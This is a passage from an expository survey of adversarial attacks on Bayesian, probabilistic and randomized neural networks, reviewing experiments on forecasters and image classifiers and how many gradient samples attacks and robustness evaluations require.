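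A small Bayesian neural network, with one hidden layer of three units, gave similar results on the wine data. Here a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The expected profit, which grows as the exponential of the squared quality, was about 1.4 with true measurements. The winery wanted the agency to estimate 3, which again requires a predicted quality of roughly 10, and a perturbation of 0.5 was enough to achieve this. With the distribution attack and a perturbation of 0.7, the model's probability that the quality exceeds 7.5 rose from nearly 0 to over 0.9.

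The benchmark was a one-step attack that estimates the gradient once and moves every input by ε in the indicated direction. On the wine network it needed a larger ε and was less stable. It did worse despite an apparent advantage, since its step as described has a Euclidean length of √11 · ε for the eleven inputs, more than three times the limit on the other attacks. Arce and colleagues did not compare the multilevel method with the plain biased ratio at the same computational cost. The experiments therefore show that the distribution attack works, but not how much of its success depends on removing the bias.

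### Experiments on classification

The classification experiment used a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten units, trained by variational inference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The attack targeted the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. Defenders use this entropy to spot inputs unlike the training data. In this experiment, those inputs came from notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. Without an attack, the network's predictions had clearly higher entropy for the letters than for the digits.

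To raise the entropy, the point attack sets g to the sampled label, written as a vector with a 1 for that class and 0 elsewhere, and sets the target to equal probabilities for all ten classes. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that entropy could barely distinguish them from letters. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, though a perturbation of the same size almost removed the difference between the two groups. On a test set of half digits and half letters, filtered to keep only the images with the lowest entropy, the perturbations sharply reduced accuracy however many images the filter kept. The distribution attack worked better than the point attack on the digits and about equally well on the letters.

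These networks have only 20 hidden units in total and the posterior is approximate, so the results can't settle whether Bayesian networks in general resist attacks, a claim that other papers examine. They do show that an attack can target a network's uncertainty, which accuracy under attack doesn't measure.

### What the attacker has to know and compute

All the attacks so far assume that the attacker knows the model and its posterior. Arce and colleagues also attacked the wine network with partial knowledge, again aiming for an estimated profit of 3 with a perturbation of 0.5. An attacker who had the training data but the wrong network architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. The remaining distance from the target was 0.73 for an attacker with only a third of the data. It was 0.43 for an attacker with only the seven most predictive of the eleven inputs, and 1.36 for one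 with only the seven least predictive.

Partial knowledge weakened the attacks much more in the two-input regression. An attacker with a different prior and a different sample of training data fell well behind on the point attack once the perturbation exceeded 0.3, and no distribution attack succeeded at any perturbation size. This is probably because a model's uncertainty depends on exactly which data it has seen, and two small datasets from the same source leave different gaps. For an attacker unsure of the model, Arce and colleagues suggest averaging over several candidates, weighted by how plausible each one is. This adds only one step to the sampling, since the attacker picks a model before drawing its parameters.

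They measure computation in posterior draws per attack step. The point attack always needs N + M draws. The number for the distribution attack varies from step to step, and for τ = 1.5 about one pick in 280 lands on level 5, which takes 32 times as many draws as level 0. They describe sampling as the most computationally demanding part, especially with Markov chain Monte Carlo methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But since the posterior does not depend on the input, an attacker can draw a large set once and reuse it for every step and every input. Each step then needs only a forward and a backward pass through the network for each draw, the same computation per draw as expectation over transformation.

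## An experiment comparing both estimators on price and electricity forecasters

The exact calculations so far are for forecasters with one or two parameters. In 2020, Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both estimators on trained networks that forecast share prices and electricity use. Reparametrization gave stronger attacks in both cases, but some of the settings favoured it, so it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from the estimator itself.

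### The forecasters and their data

Both kinds of forecaster have the recurrent design described earlier, with Gaussian outputs.

The price forecasters use daily prices of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from January 1990 to December 2000. An input is 241 consecutive prices of one share, roughly a year of trading, and the network forecasts the next ten. Dang-Nhu and colleagues divided the data into eight overlapping four-year periods, training on the first three years of each and testing on the fourth, so the test years run from 1993 to 2000. They trained four networks per period, 32 in total, and had on the order of a million test inputs. Each network has a single LSTM layer of 25 units and takes less than an hour to train. It reads and predicts daily returns, but the conversion from prices to returns is differentiable, so the attacker can perturb the prices.

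For electricity, they attacked an existing network with three LSTM layers of 40 units. It follows DeepAR, a design that Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. The data are the hourly consumption of 370 households from 2011 to 2014. The network takes a week of data (168 hours) and forecasts the next 24 hours. Its training data end in August 2014, and the attack used 2,590 sequences from September.

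### The search and the size of the perturbations

In the attacker's objective, ‖δ‖ + c · φ, a small penalty weight c leaves the input almost unchanged, while a large one brings the forecast close to the target but requires a larger perturbation. The best c for a given perturbation limit ε isn't known in advance, so Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran the whole search for nine values of c on the price data, from 0.01 to 1,000,000 in factors of ten, and for 18 values between 0.1 and 300 on the electricity data. They kept the best result whose perturbation was within the limit.

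Each search took 1,000 steps with 50 sampled paths per step. The searches for one price input used 450,000 paths for each target, and those for one electricity input used 900,000. On a single graphics card, attacking all the test inputs of one price network took about 24 hours, far longer than training it. A batch of 256 electricity sequences took about three hours, so the full test set would take about 30 hours.

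The experiment measures the size of a perturbation with a relative norm, which divides each change δ_i by the value x_i it alters and takes the square root of the sum of the squares of these ratios. Multiplying all the prices of a share and the changes to them by ten therefore leaves the size the same. The table shows how much each value changes at the main perturbation sizes in the experiment if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

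| Data | Perturbation size | One value | Ten values | 100 values | Every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.51% | 0.16% | 0.10% |
| Prices | 0.1 | 10% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| Electricity | 0.8 | 80% | 25% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 100% | 32% | 10% | 7.7% |

Changing every price by 0.64% is less subtle for the network than it looks on a price chart, because the network takes returns as input. If the attacker raises one day's price by 0.64% and lowers the next day's by the same amount, the return between them changes by about 1.3 percentage points, which is of the same order as an ordinary day's movement in a share.

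### Buy and sell decisions

In the first attack, the network classifies each share as buy, sell or uncertain. The statistic is the return after ten days, and the threshold is the average true return over all shares. The network samples 10,000 paths and computes a 95% confidence interval for the expected return. The label is buy if the whole interval lies above the threshold, sell if it lies below, and uncertain otherwise. The attacker tries to turn every buy or uncertain share into a sell, and every sell or uncertain share into a buy. The targets are 3 percentage points beyond the threshold, which leaves room for a confidence interval about one point wide.

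At a perturbation size of 0.1, the attack with reparametrization succeeded in 16% more cases than the attack with the score function. Dang-Nhu and colleagues report a 90% success rate on test inputs at this size in their conference slides. If that figure is for the reparametrization attack, the score function attack still succeeded in most cases, either 74% or 78% depending on whether the 16% means percentage points or a relative increase. Neither attack had much success at sizes below about 0.01.

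Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked forecasts conditioned on the price after ten days. For this test they ran only the reparametrization attack, which succeeded in about 80% of cases at size 0.1. Comparing this rate with the one for the attack without an observation doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because they also changed the statistic from the return after ten days to the return after five.

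### Losses in a trading strategy

The second attack targets a trader who buys the shares with the highest forecast returns and shorts those with the lowest. With ten shares on each side and a ten-day holding period, the strategy gained just under 1% per trade without an attack. This was about the same as with a deterministic LSTM, though the probabilistic forecaster needed at least 1,000 sampled paths to match it.

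To reverse the ranking, the attacker gives each share a target return on the opposite side of the threshold from its true return and one tenth as far away. A share that will beat the threshold by 10 percentage points gets a target 1 point below it. Reparametrization again did significantly better than the score function. A perturbation of size 0.016 was enough to make the strategy lose money. The slides report a daily loss of 13% at size 0.1, but this is probably the loss per trade, since the strategy holds its shares for ten days.

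These losses assume a very powerful attacker. The attacker needs the true future returns to set the targets, and could trade on those returns directly. The attacker can also alter any of the past 241 prices of every share without affecting the true future prices. Dang-Nhu and colleagues motivate the attack with market manipulation, but a trader who moves prices by buying and selling cannot change past prices. The experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the networks are than of how much a manipulator could earn.

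### Electricity forecasts

For electricity, the statistic is the consumption forecast for the 18th hour. The attacker's targets are 50% below and 50% above the original forecast. With reparametrization and a perturbation of size 1.0, the forecast fell by at least 20% for 70% of the sequences. The score-function estimator lowered forecasts less at the same perturbation sizes.

At size 0.8, reparametrization lowered the forecast by a median of 20% in one attack and raised it by a median of about 15% in the other. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the dataset, because they saw none with share prices. Even the stronger attack covered less than half the distance to its target. The lowered forecasts usually followed the original for the first few hours and then fell below it, as one would expect when the attack targets only hour 18.

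The perturbations for electricity are about ten times as large as those for prices, but this doesn't mean that the electricity network is ten times as robust, because the attacker was trying to cause a larger change. The goal was to change forecast consumption by half, compared with a few percentage points for a share's forecast return.

### More samples or more steps

An attacker with a fixed number of sampled paths can take a few accurate steps or many noisy ones. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared these options on the price data with c = 1,000 by plotting the attack loss against the total number of paths. They found a trade-off between the speed of convergence and the final loss, and chose 50 paths per step as a compromise.

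The same trade-off appears when plain gradient descent minimizes x²/2 from x = 10. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and one sample of the gradient has a variance of 1. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the minimum.

| Total samples | 1 sample per step | 50 samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.23 (500 steps) | 3.5 (10 steps) |
| 5,000 | 0.23 (5,000 steps) | 0.03 (100 steps) |

With one sample per step, the search gets near the minimum quickly and then jitters around it, because every step adds new noise. Taking more steps doesn't help unless the step size shrinks. With 50 samples per step, the search needs more sampled paths in total to get near the minimum, but it settles about seven times closer.

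The right compromise depends on the variance of a single sample. Dang-Nhu and colleagues ran this test only with reparametrization, then used 50 paths for both estimators. A noisier estimator does better with more samples per step or smaller steps, so the score function may have done worse than it could have with the same total computation.

Their optimizers also put the score-function attack at a disadvantage. RMSProp, which they used on prices, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which includes the noise. If the noise is three times as large as the signal, the average progress per step falls to about a third of what an exact gradient would give. The score-function attack would then move in the right direction but more slowly, and some of its failures after 1,000 steps might have succeeded with more steps.

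### The missing baseline

Dang-Nhu and colleagues give a formula for the score-function estimator that has no baseline. They cite earlier work on variational inference for the claim that this estimator has high variance, and do not report measuring the variance of either estimator in their own networks. The experiment therefore compares reparametrization with the simplest form of the score-function estimator, and only by how well the attacks succeed.

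For share prices, a baseline would probably have changed little, since it mainly removes the noise that comes from the statistic's mean. The statistic here is a return, whose mean is small compared with its spread. A rough calculation shows that the score function's problem lies elsewhere. Treat the ten-day return as the sum of ten daily returns, ignore the feedback between days, and suppose that changing the input shifts every day's mean at a rate μ′ and every day's spread at a rate σ′. The variance of one path's gradient is then

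10σ′² for reparametrization, and

200μ′² + 280σ′² for the score function with a baseline.

The score-function estimator therefore needs at least 28 times as many paths as the reparametrization estimator to be as accurate, so its 50 paths estimate the gradient less accurately than two reparametrized paths. This makes the ranking in the price experiment believable even though the score-function estimator had no baseline.

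The electricity result is less secure. The statistic there is a level of consumption, which can be many times larger than the uncertainty in the forecast. In the earlier example of 24 independent forecasts whose mean was ten times their spread, a baseline cut the score function's variance from 2,425 to 25. If the electricity forecasts are similar, much of the gap between the estimators could come from omitting a baseline. Reparametrization would probably still do better, but by less. Dang-Nhu and colleagues have published their code and trained networks, so checking this would take little work.

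The rest of the design is sound for a narrow comparison. Both attacks use the same networks, objective and number of paths, and the price results cover eight test years. But the experiment uses only one sample count, so it can't show how many paths the score function would need to match reparametrization. All the networks have Gaussian outputs, and the forecasts are at most 24 steps long, so we can't learn much from them about the chaotic sequences in which reparametrization breaks down.

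### Limit orders, which nobody attacked

All the statistics in these attacks are smooth, the kind on which reparametrization does best. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also forecast several quantities that they did not attack. One is the chance that a limit sell order succeeds within ten days, which happens if the price reaches a set level, such as 5% above the last known price. The statistic is 1 if the highest of the ten prices reaches that level and 0 otherwise.

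Sampling improved this forecast more than any other in the main comparison. The probabilistic network scored 0.94 and a deterministic LSTM scored 1.51 on a measure that compares forecast probabilities with what happened, where lower is better. For European call options, whose payoff has no jumps, the scores were 0.98 and 1.12.

A limit order is therefore a natural target, but because its statistic jumps, only the score-function estimator could be used to attack it without modification. In their slides, Dang-Nhu and colleagues list non-differentiable statistics as a case where REINFORCE has the advantage, but their experiments don't test this. Their conclusion that reparametrization is crucial for attacks with small perturbations should be limited to smooth statistics.

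### Later attacks on forecasters

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a forecaster since 2020. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked DeepAR networks on exchange rates, road traffic, electricity use and a collection of daily series, using the same relative norm but only the reparametrization estimator. Their statistic was the set of forecast values at chosen times, which is again smooth. It could contain several values, whereas the 2020 attack used a single number.

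Yoon and colleagues were mainly interested in defence. Randomized smoothing multiplies each past value by 1 plus Gaussian noise, with fresh noise for every sampled path. They prove that this limits how far the forecast distribution can move, in proportion to the size of the perturbation. In experiments, smoothing usually reduced the error under moderate and large perturbations, but sometimes made forecasts slightly worse under small ones. They have no such proof for adding noise to the training data, but it worked better, with strong gains at every perturbation size, and it even tended to improve forecasts that nobody had attacked.

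Smoothing adds a second source of randomness, but its distribution is fixed, so the attacker can handle it with expectation over transformation. An attacker who ignores the smoothing follows the gradient of the unsmoothed forecaster and may overstate how well the defence works.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested the same defence on forecasts of vehicle movements in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They attacked two networks that sample possible future paths of a car, using projected gradient descent to increase the average distance between the predicted and true positions. They perturbed the car's control inputs, such as its acceleration, so that a car could still drive the altered past path. On recordings from German roundabouts, a perturbation limit of 0.25 metres raised the average error of a network called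 Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. The error of the other network, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres.

Averaging 20 forecasts from noisy positions cut the error of Trajectron++ under attack to 1.41 metres, but nearly tripled its error on unperturbed inputs to 0.34 metres. When Schumann and colleagues also trained the network with noise in the control inputs, the error under attack fell to 0.49 metres. The choice of estimator may affect these results because Trajectron++ is a conditional variational autoencoder, which samples a hidden variable before it predicts a path. If the perturbation changes the distribution of that variable and the attacker treats the sampled value as a constant, the gradient misses part of the effect, and the network looks more robust than it is.

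Since 2025, attention has moved to large pretrained models that forecast series they were not trained on. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested a set of standard attacks on them and found that small perturbations could badly degrade a forecast or pull it to a chosen target. The study left defences such as adversarial training to later work. How much the choice of estimator matters for such a model depends on the form of its output. Some forecasters, as Yoon and colleagues note, produce the quantiles of the forecast directly, without sampling, so the attacker can compute the gradient exactly and needs neither estimator. If a model instead samples its output from a list of discrete values, the attacker cannot use ordinary reparametrization and has to use the score function or a relaxation.

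Weather models such as GenCast pose a different difficulty. They produce each forecast by removing noise from a random field over many steps, then use the result as an input to the next forecast. The noise is easy to reparametrize, but differentiating through the whole chain is impractical. Researchers have attacked these models through an approximation of the sampling procedure, making them forecast false extreme weather events and miss real ones. The attacker then has to consider the bias from this approximation as well as the variance of the estimate.

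## Experiments on how many samples an attack on a randomized classifier needs

In most randomized classifiers the input doesn't affect the random draws, so an attacker can use expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over draws, and only has to choose how many draws to use. If the attacker uses too few, the network looks more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues named this problem "stochastic gradients" in 2018, when they re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or noisy. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other in part.

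Three of the seven drew random numbers when classifying an image.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the designers' strongest attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilding the image after dropping random pixels, or from patches of clean images | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | single-step attack only | 0% |

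The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack that averages over many more patterns and dismissed it as computationally impossible. The result in the second row can't be attributed to averaging alone, because the attack also had to approximate a derivative for the rebuilding steps, which have no useful one. For activation pruning, Athalye and colleagues found ten draws per step sufficient but don't report results for other numbers.

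### The angle between two random gradients

Däubener and Fischer varied the number of samples and also worked out why it matters. The attacker computes a perturbation δ from one set of random draws, and the network classifies the perturbed input with another. The two sets give slightly different networks with different boundaries between the classes, so the shortest way across one boundary is not the shortest way across the other.

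Their main theorem covers classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly with both sets of draws. For a rival class c, let m_c be the margin at test time, which is the true label's score minus the rival's. Let g_c be the gradient along which this margin falls fastest, and α_c the angle between g_c and δ. The label survives the attack if and only if, for every rival,

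m_c / (‖g_c‖ · cos α_c) > ‖δ‖,

where the left side counts as infinite when cos α_c is zero or negative. The left side is the distance to the boundary in the direction the attacker chose.

For example, if an input has two pixels, one rival class, a margin of 1 and a test-time gradient of (3, 4), the nearest point on the boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away, because the gradient has length 5. If the attacker's own draws give the direction (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the boundary is 0.33 away in that direction. An attack limited to perturbations of length 0.25 then fails, although a perturbation of length 0.2 along (3, 4) would have worked. If the draws give the direction (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and no perturbation along that line succeeds, however long.

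Real networks aren't linear, so Däubener and Fischer also proved a version for smooth ones. Its condition guarantees robustness, but it is so strict that almost no image met it for larger perturbations. The linear condition was more useful in practice. For small perturbations, the share of 100 FashionMNIST clothing images that satisfied it was close to the accuracy under attack.

### From one attack sample to a thousand

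The angle depends on how noisy the gradient is compared with its mean. Däubener and Fischer could not derive the expected angle exactly, but a simple approximation works when the noise is spread over many pixels. Let r be the variance of the gradient over single draws, summed over all pixels and divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. An attacker who averages S draws and takes one step of fixed Euclidean length reduces the margin, on average, by about

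1/√(1 + r/S)

of what the exact mean gradient would achieve. To get 90% of the possible effect, the attacker needs S to be a little over 4r.

The paper's measurements allow a rough estimate of r for two networks trained on FashionMNIST, which have random weights and the same architecture. One is a Bayesian network trained by variational inference, with an r of about 3. The other, an "infinite mixture", learns its weight distribution by maximizing the likelihood of the averaged prediction. Its gradients are about three times as noisy as the Bayesian network's, which gives it an r of about 28.

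| Attack samples | Bayesian network, estimated share of the possible effect | Infinite mixture, estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 19% |
| 10 | 88% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 99% |

The experiments fit this pattern. Däubener and Fischer attacked these two networks, two networks that add noise to the input, and two CIFAR-10 classifiers with dropout, using between 1 and 1,000 draws. Accuracy fell as the number of draws rose. But going from 100 draws to 1,000 made very little difference for the Bayesian network, and neither did using more than one draw make much difference for the network with weaker input noise. Evaluating every network with the same number of draws will therefore tend to overestimate the robustness of the noisier ones.

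They found the same trend on CIFAR-100 with a large adversarially trained network whose last layer they made random. Robust accuracy was 48.0% with one attack sample, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The average cosine between the perturbation and the test-time gradient rose from 0.203 to 0.255 and 0.268. An r of 0.9 reproduces all three cosines to within 0.003 and implies a limit of about 0.28 with unlimited samples, so ten samples came close to the limit. The limit is far below 1 partly because the attack capped the change to each pixel, and a perturbation that changes every pixel by the same amount can't fully line up with a gradient that is large in some pixels and small in others.

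Most of these attacks take a single step, so the accuracies are better for comparing sample counts than for judging how robust the networks are. Däubener and Fischer also ran 100-step attacks with fresh draws at each step. Such an attack uses 100 versions of the network even with one draw per step, but more draws per step still made it stronger.

### How many draws the defender uses

Däubener and Fischer found that a defender who averages more draws at test time is hardly any easier to attack, even though the test-time gradient becomes less random and closer to the attacker's. The attacks in this table used 100 draws.

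| Network | Clean accuracy, 1 test draw | Clean accuracy, 100 test draws | Robust accuracy, 1 test draw | Robust accuracy, 100 test draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 83.0% | 85.2% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture | 79.2% | 85.7% | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Noise added to the input (variance 0.1) | 85.8% | 88.3% | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout with probability 0.6 | 92.7% | 93.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

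Averaging more test draws makes the angle smaller but also shortens the gradient, because it reduces the noise that adds length. These two changes cancel in the expected value of ‖g_c‖ · cos α_c, the product the theorem depends on. The infinite mixture gained more than three points, but its clean accuracy rose by more than six, so more draws probably just made it a better classifier.

Däubener and Fischer conclude that extra attack samples cannot remove the whole effect of the randomness. Even an attacker with the exact mean gradient faces a test-time network that differs from the mean, so the cosine stays below 1. This is true, but how much it helps the defender depends on which attackers are compared. By the same approximation, an attacker who knew the test draws could reduce the margin √(1 + r/S′) times as much as one who knew only the mean gradient, where S′ is the number of test draws.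 For the infinite mixture, this factor is about 5.4 with one test draw and 1.13 with 100. For an attacker who can't know the draws, the mean gradient is the best direction, and taking enough samples brings the attack arbitrarily close to it.

The paper suggests that the angle might also explain why earlier researchers found random networks more accurate than deterministic ones under long attacks. Another possible reason is that averaging over noise shortens the mean gradient itself, a benefit that would remain even if the defender published the random numbers.

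### Random image transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence published in 2019, applies a random sequence of operations such as blurring, cropping and colour changes to each image. Its designers reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* and found two problems with the original evaluation.

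One problem with the attack was bias in its gradient estimates. Some of the operations have no derivative, so the defence's designers had trained small neural networks to imitate nearly all the operations and differentiated those networks instead. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the classifier kept 52% accuracy under this attack. When Sitawarin and colleagues used exact derivatives wherever they exist, accuracy fell to 25%. They also tested a version of the defence with only differentiable operations. Its accuracy was 65% when the attack used the imitations, 41% when it treated every operation as if it left the image unchanged, and 26% when it used the exact gradient. All these attacks averaged over random draws, so the differences in accuracy come from the derivatives.

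The other problem was variance. To study it, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using only differentiable operations. It applies up to 14 transformations to each of 20 copies of the image and averages the class probabilities. They measured the spread of the gradient in three ways that gave similar rankings:

- the variance across draws of the sign of each pixel's gradient, averaged over pixels;
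- the cosine between each draw's gradient and the mean;
- the share of pixels where the two have the same sign.

For the standard attack, the variance was 0.97, close to the variance of 1 for a fair coin that lands on +1 or −1. A single draw therefore agreed with the mean on the sign of a pixel at most about 59% of the time.

The standard attack, which averages the cross-entropy losses of ten draws, left 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette at a perturbation limit of 16/255. Sitawarin and colleagues changed this attack in three ways. They replaced the cross-entropy with a linear loss, the highest rival logit minus the true label's logit, computed from logits averaged over the draws. They halved the gradient that flows through the main blocks of the network, which gives more weight to the shortcuts around them. They added momentum, which moves the image along a decaying sum of past gradients instead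 of the latest one.

| Attack on the Imagenette defence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8% |
| New loss and halved gradients, no momentum | 51% |
| Momentum only | 23% |
| All three changes | 6.3% |

Momentum helped the most, probably because it averages over draws from earlier steps without computing new gradients. With a decay factor of 0.9, the running sum is about as informative as 19 equally weighted steps, so an attack with ten draws per step effectively uses 190 draws. The best decay factor varied across settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues combined several running sums with different factors.

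The loss result is an exception to the advice that an attacker should average the same quantity as the defender. This defence averages probabilities, but the attack that averaged probabilities was weaker than the one that averaged logits. The linear loss gave the gradients with the lowest variance, and it avoids the vanishing gradients that arise when a network assigns almost all the probability to one class. The lower variance apparently outweighed the mismatch between what the attacker and defender averaged.

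On CIFAR-10 the new attack reduced accuracy only from 33.8% to 29.9%, so the size of the improvement on Imagenette may be partly due to that particular defence.

When all ten draws in a step shared the same transformations in the same order, accuracy under the standard attack fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. This result is hard to interpret because the measured variance dropped only from 0.97 to 0.94. That variance covers only the spread among draws that share an order, so it is a poor measure of how well the gradient matches the mean over all orders.

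### More samples per step or more steps

An attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations can spread them over many steps or concentrate them in a few. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the numbers of steps and samples separately on the same Imagenette defence, without momentum boosting. The rows below give robust accuracy. Repeating the run with 200 steps and ten samples changed the accuracy by about one percentage point.

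| Steps × samples | Gradients per image | Standard loss | Linear loss | Linear loss, halved gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 500 | 82.3% | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| 200 × 5 | 1,000 | 74.8% | 70.7% | 66.9% |
| 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 74.5% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 76.1% | 62.5% | 59.6% |
| 800 × 10 | 8,000 | 71.7% | 58.3% | 51.7% |

The rows all use different amounts of computation, but the gain per doubling can be compared. Starting from 200 steps of ten samples, doubling the samples lowered accuracy by about 4 points with the linear loss alone and 3 points with the halved gradients added. Quadrupling the steps lowered it by about 8 and 11 points, or roughly 4 and 5.5 per doubling. Extra steps were therefore at least as good a use of computation as extra samples.

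This agrees with a bound that Sitawarin and colleagues quote for smooth, convex problems, in which the error after T steps is of order 1/T + σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging n samples per step gives σ = σ₁/√n, where σ₁ is the standard deviation for a single sample. If the total number of gradients N = nT is fixed, the bound becomes n/N + σ₁/√N. Only the first term depends on n, and it is smallest with one sample per step.

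That result assumes a well-chosen step size, and a poor choice is usually what makes single-sample attacks go wrong. Consider a pixel whose gradient has a mean one tenth the size of its standard deviation. A single sample gets the gradient's sign right 54% of the time, and an average of 100 samples gets it right 84% of the time. If each step moves the pixel by a quarter of the perturbation limit, the single-sample attack moves it back and forth across the permitted range, and on average it ends up only 26% of the way to the correct edge. With 100 samples per step, it gets 94% of the way. With a single sample and steps of a fiftieth of the limit, it gets 88% of the way but needs several hundred steps.

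An attack that draws one sample per step follows the average of the losses, as explained earlier, so a linear loss suits it better than cross-entropy. A graphics card can process the samples of one step in parallel but must run the steps one after another, so an attack with fewer steps and more samples per step may finish sooner even when it uses more computation.

### Classifiers that clean the input with a diffusion model

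Attacking diffusion purification with many samples takes a lot of computation, because every gradient has to pass through a long chain of denoising steps. The best-known version of this defense is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to Liu and Wei, that first paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, with an approximate gradient. They say a later re-evaluation found 46.84%, using projected gradient ascent with full gradients and averaging over draws.

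*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives slightly different numbers for the same history, with 71.29% for Nie and colleagues and 51.13% for a 2023 re-evaluation by Lee and Kim. These numbers and the earlier pair probably refer to classifiers of different sizes behind the same purifier, in which case the 46.84% also comes from Lee and Kim.

Li and colleagues then ran their own attack on 512 test images, using 200 steps, 20 draws per step and exact gradients, and checked whether more computation would help.

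| Draws per step | Steps | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 45.8% |
| 40 | 200 | 45.6% |
| 20 | 400 | 46.2% |

The differences are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which is over a point, so 4,000 gradients per image seem to be enough for this attack.

Li and colleagues also replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones, leaving randomness only in the noise added at the start. Robust accuracy fell to 41.2%, so randomness in the denoising adds perhaps 5 points, and part of that may come from other differences between the two procedures.

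Liu and Wei's own averaged attack left 59.3%, far above these results, and their measurements suggest why. Two perturbations, each computed with its own fixed set of random numbers for the purifier, had an average correlation of only 0.08. The averaged perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with one computed with the test's own random numbers. If the earlier approximation holds for whole perturbations as well as for single gradients, the 0.08 correlation implies that r is about 11. Even unlimited averaging would then raise the 0.17 only to about 0.29, the square root of 0.08, so their averaged attack would have reached about 60% of the alignment available to an attacker who doesn't know the test draws.

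Liu and Wei argue that robustness falls steadily as this correlation rises, but they have no results for correlations between 0.2 and 1. If the limit is near 0.29, an attacker who has to guess the random numbers can't reach most of that range, and the attack's success should level off, as Li and colleagues found. The 23.7% that Liu and Wei measured with known random numbers, and the 16.8% that they cite from a separate study of the same kind, would then apply to a more powerful attacker. The difference between about 46% and 24% is a reasonable estimate of how much this defence gains from keeping its random numbers secret, although the two figures come from different experiments.

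### Training a network to make its gradients disagree

If noisy gradients force an attacker to take more samples, a defender might try to make them noisier. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place small trainable filters in front of a fixed classifier. They train the filters to preserve the classifier's predictions while making the gradients through different filters point in different directions. They measure how well two filters' gradients agree by their squared cosine similarity, which they call "gradient consensus". On ImageNet, a ResNet with this defence had 74.3% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 67.0% for DiffPure, but the attacker in that test did not know about the defence.

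Guesmi and Shafique's theorem bounds how well a perturbation computed on one filter works on the others, but it doesn't cover a perturbation computed on all of them together. They trained four filters, and an attacker who knows them can average their gradients with no sampling error. Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so that the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Their average then has a cosine of 0.5 with each, so a step along it has half the effect on each filter that an attack on that filter alone would have. Doubling the perturbation would make up the loss, at least while the network stays roughly linear. The proof also scales the transferred effect by the squared cosine, whereas to first order the effect is proportional to the cosine. At a cosine of 0.1, the proof's estimate is therefore ten times too small.

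A finite set of filters is therefore a weak source of randomness. Randomization has more promise when there are too many possible draws to enumerate, since r can then grow without limit. Even so, the attacker can average more draws. The remaining protection comes from the shorter mean gradient and does not depend on keeping the draws secret.

### Deciding whether the sample count is high enough

An evaluator can check the gradient before running a full attack by computing it twice, with independent batches of n draws, and taking the cosine between the results. By the approximation above, this cosine is about 1/(1 + r/n), and its square root estimates the share of the possible effect that a single step achieves.

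| Cosine between two batches | Estimated share of the possible effect |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 71% |
| 0.81 | 90% |

If two batches of ten draws have a cosine of 0.25, then r is about 30 and a single step needs about 130 draws to reach 90%. An attack with many small steps or momentum can use fewer draws per step. The evaluator should repeat the check at partly perturbed images, because the gradient's noise may be different there. The check can't detect bias, since two batches computed with the same wrong derivative may agree perfectly. It can also miss rare draws with very large gradients.

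The more common check is to double the number of draws and the number of steps separately until robust accuracy stops falling, as Li and colleagues did. With 512 images and an accuracy near 46%, the standard error from the choice of images is about 2 percentage points, so comparisons should use the same images.

Accuracy under attack can level off as the sample count rises even when a stronger attack would reduce it much further. In the experiments on random transformations, the standard attack left accuracy at 74.8%, 74.5% and 76.1% with 5, 10 and 20 draws. An evaluator who looked only at those numbers would have concluded that the sample count was high enough and the defence was strong, but a better loss and optimizer reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Even that attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off. The evaluator therefore has to vary the loss and the optimizer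 as well as the sample count.

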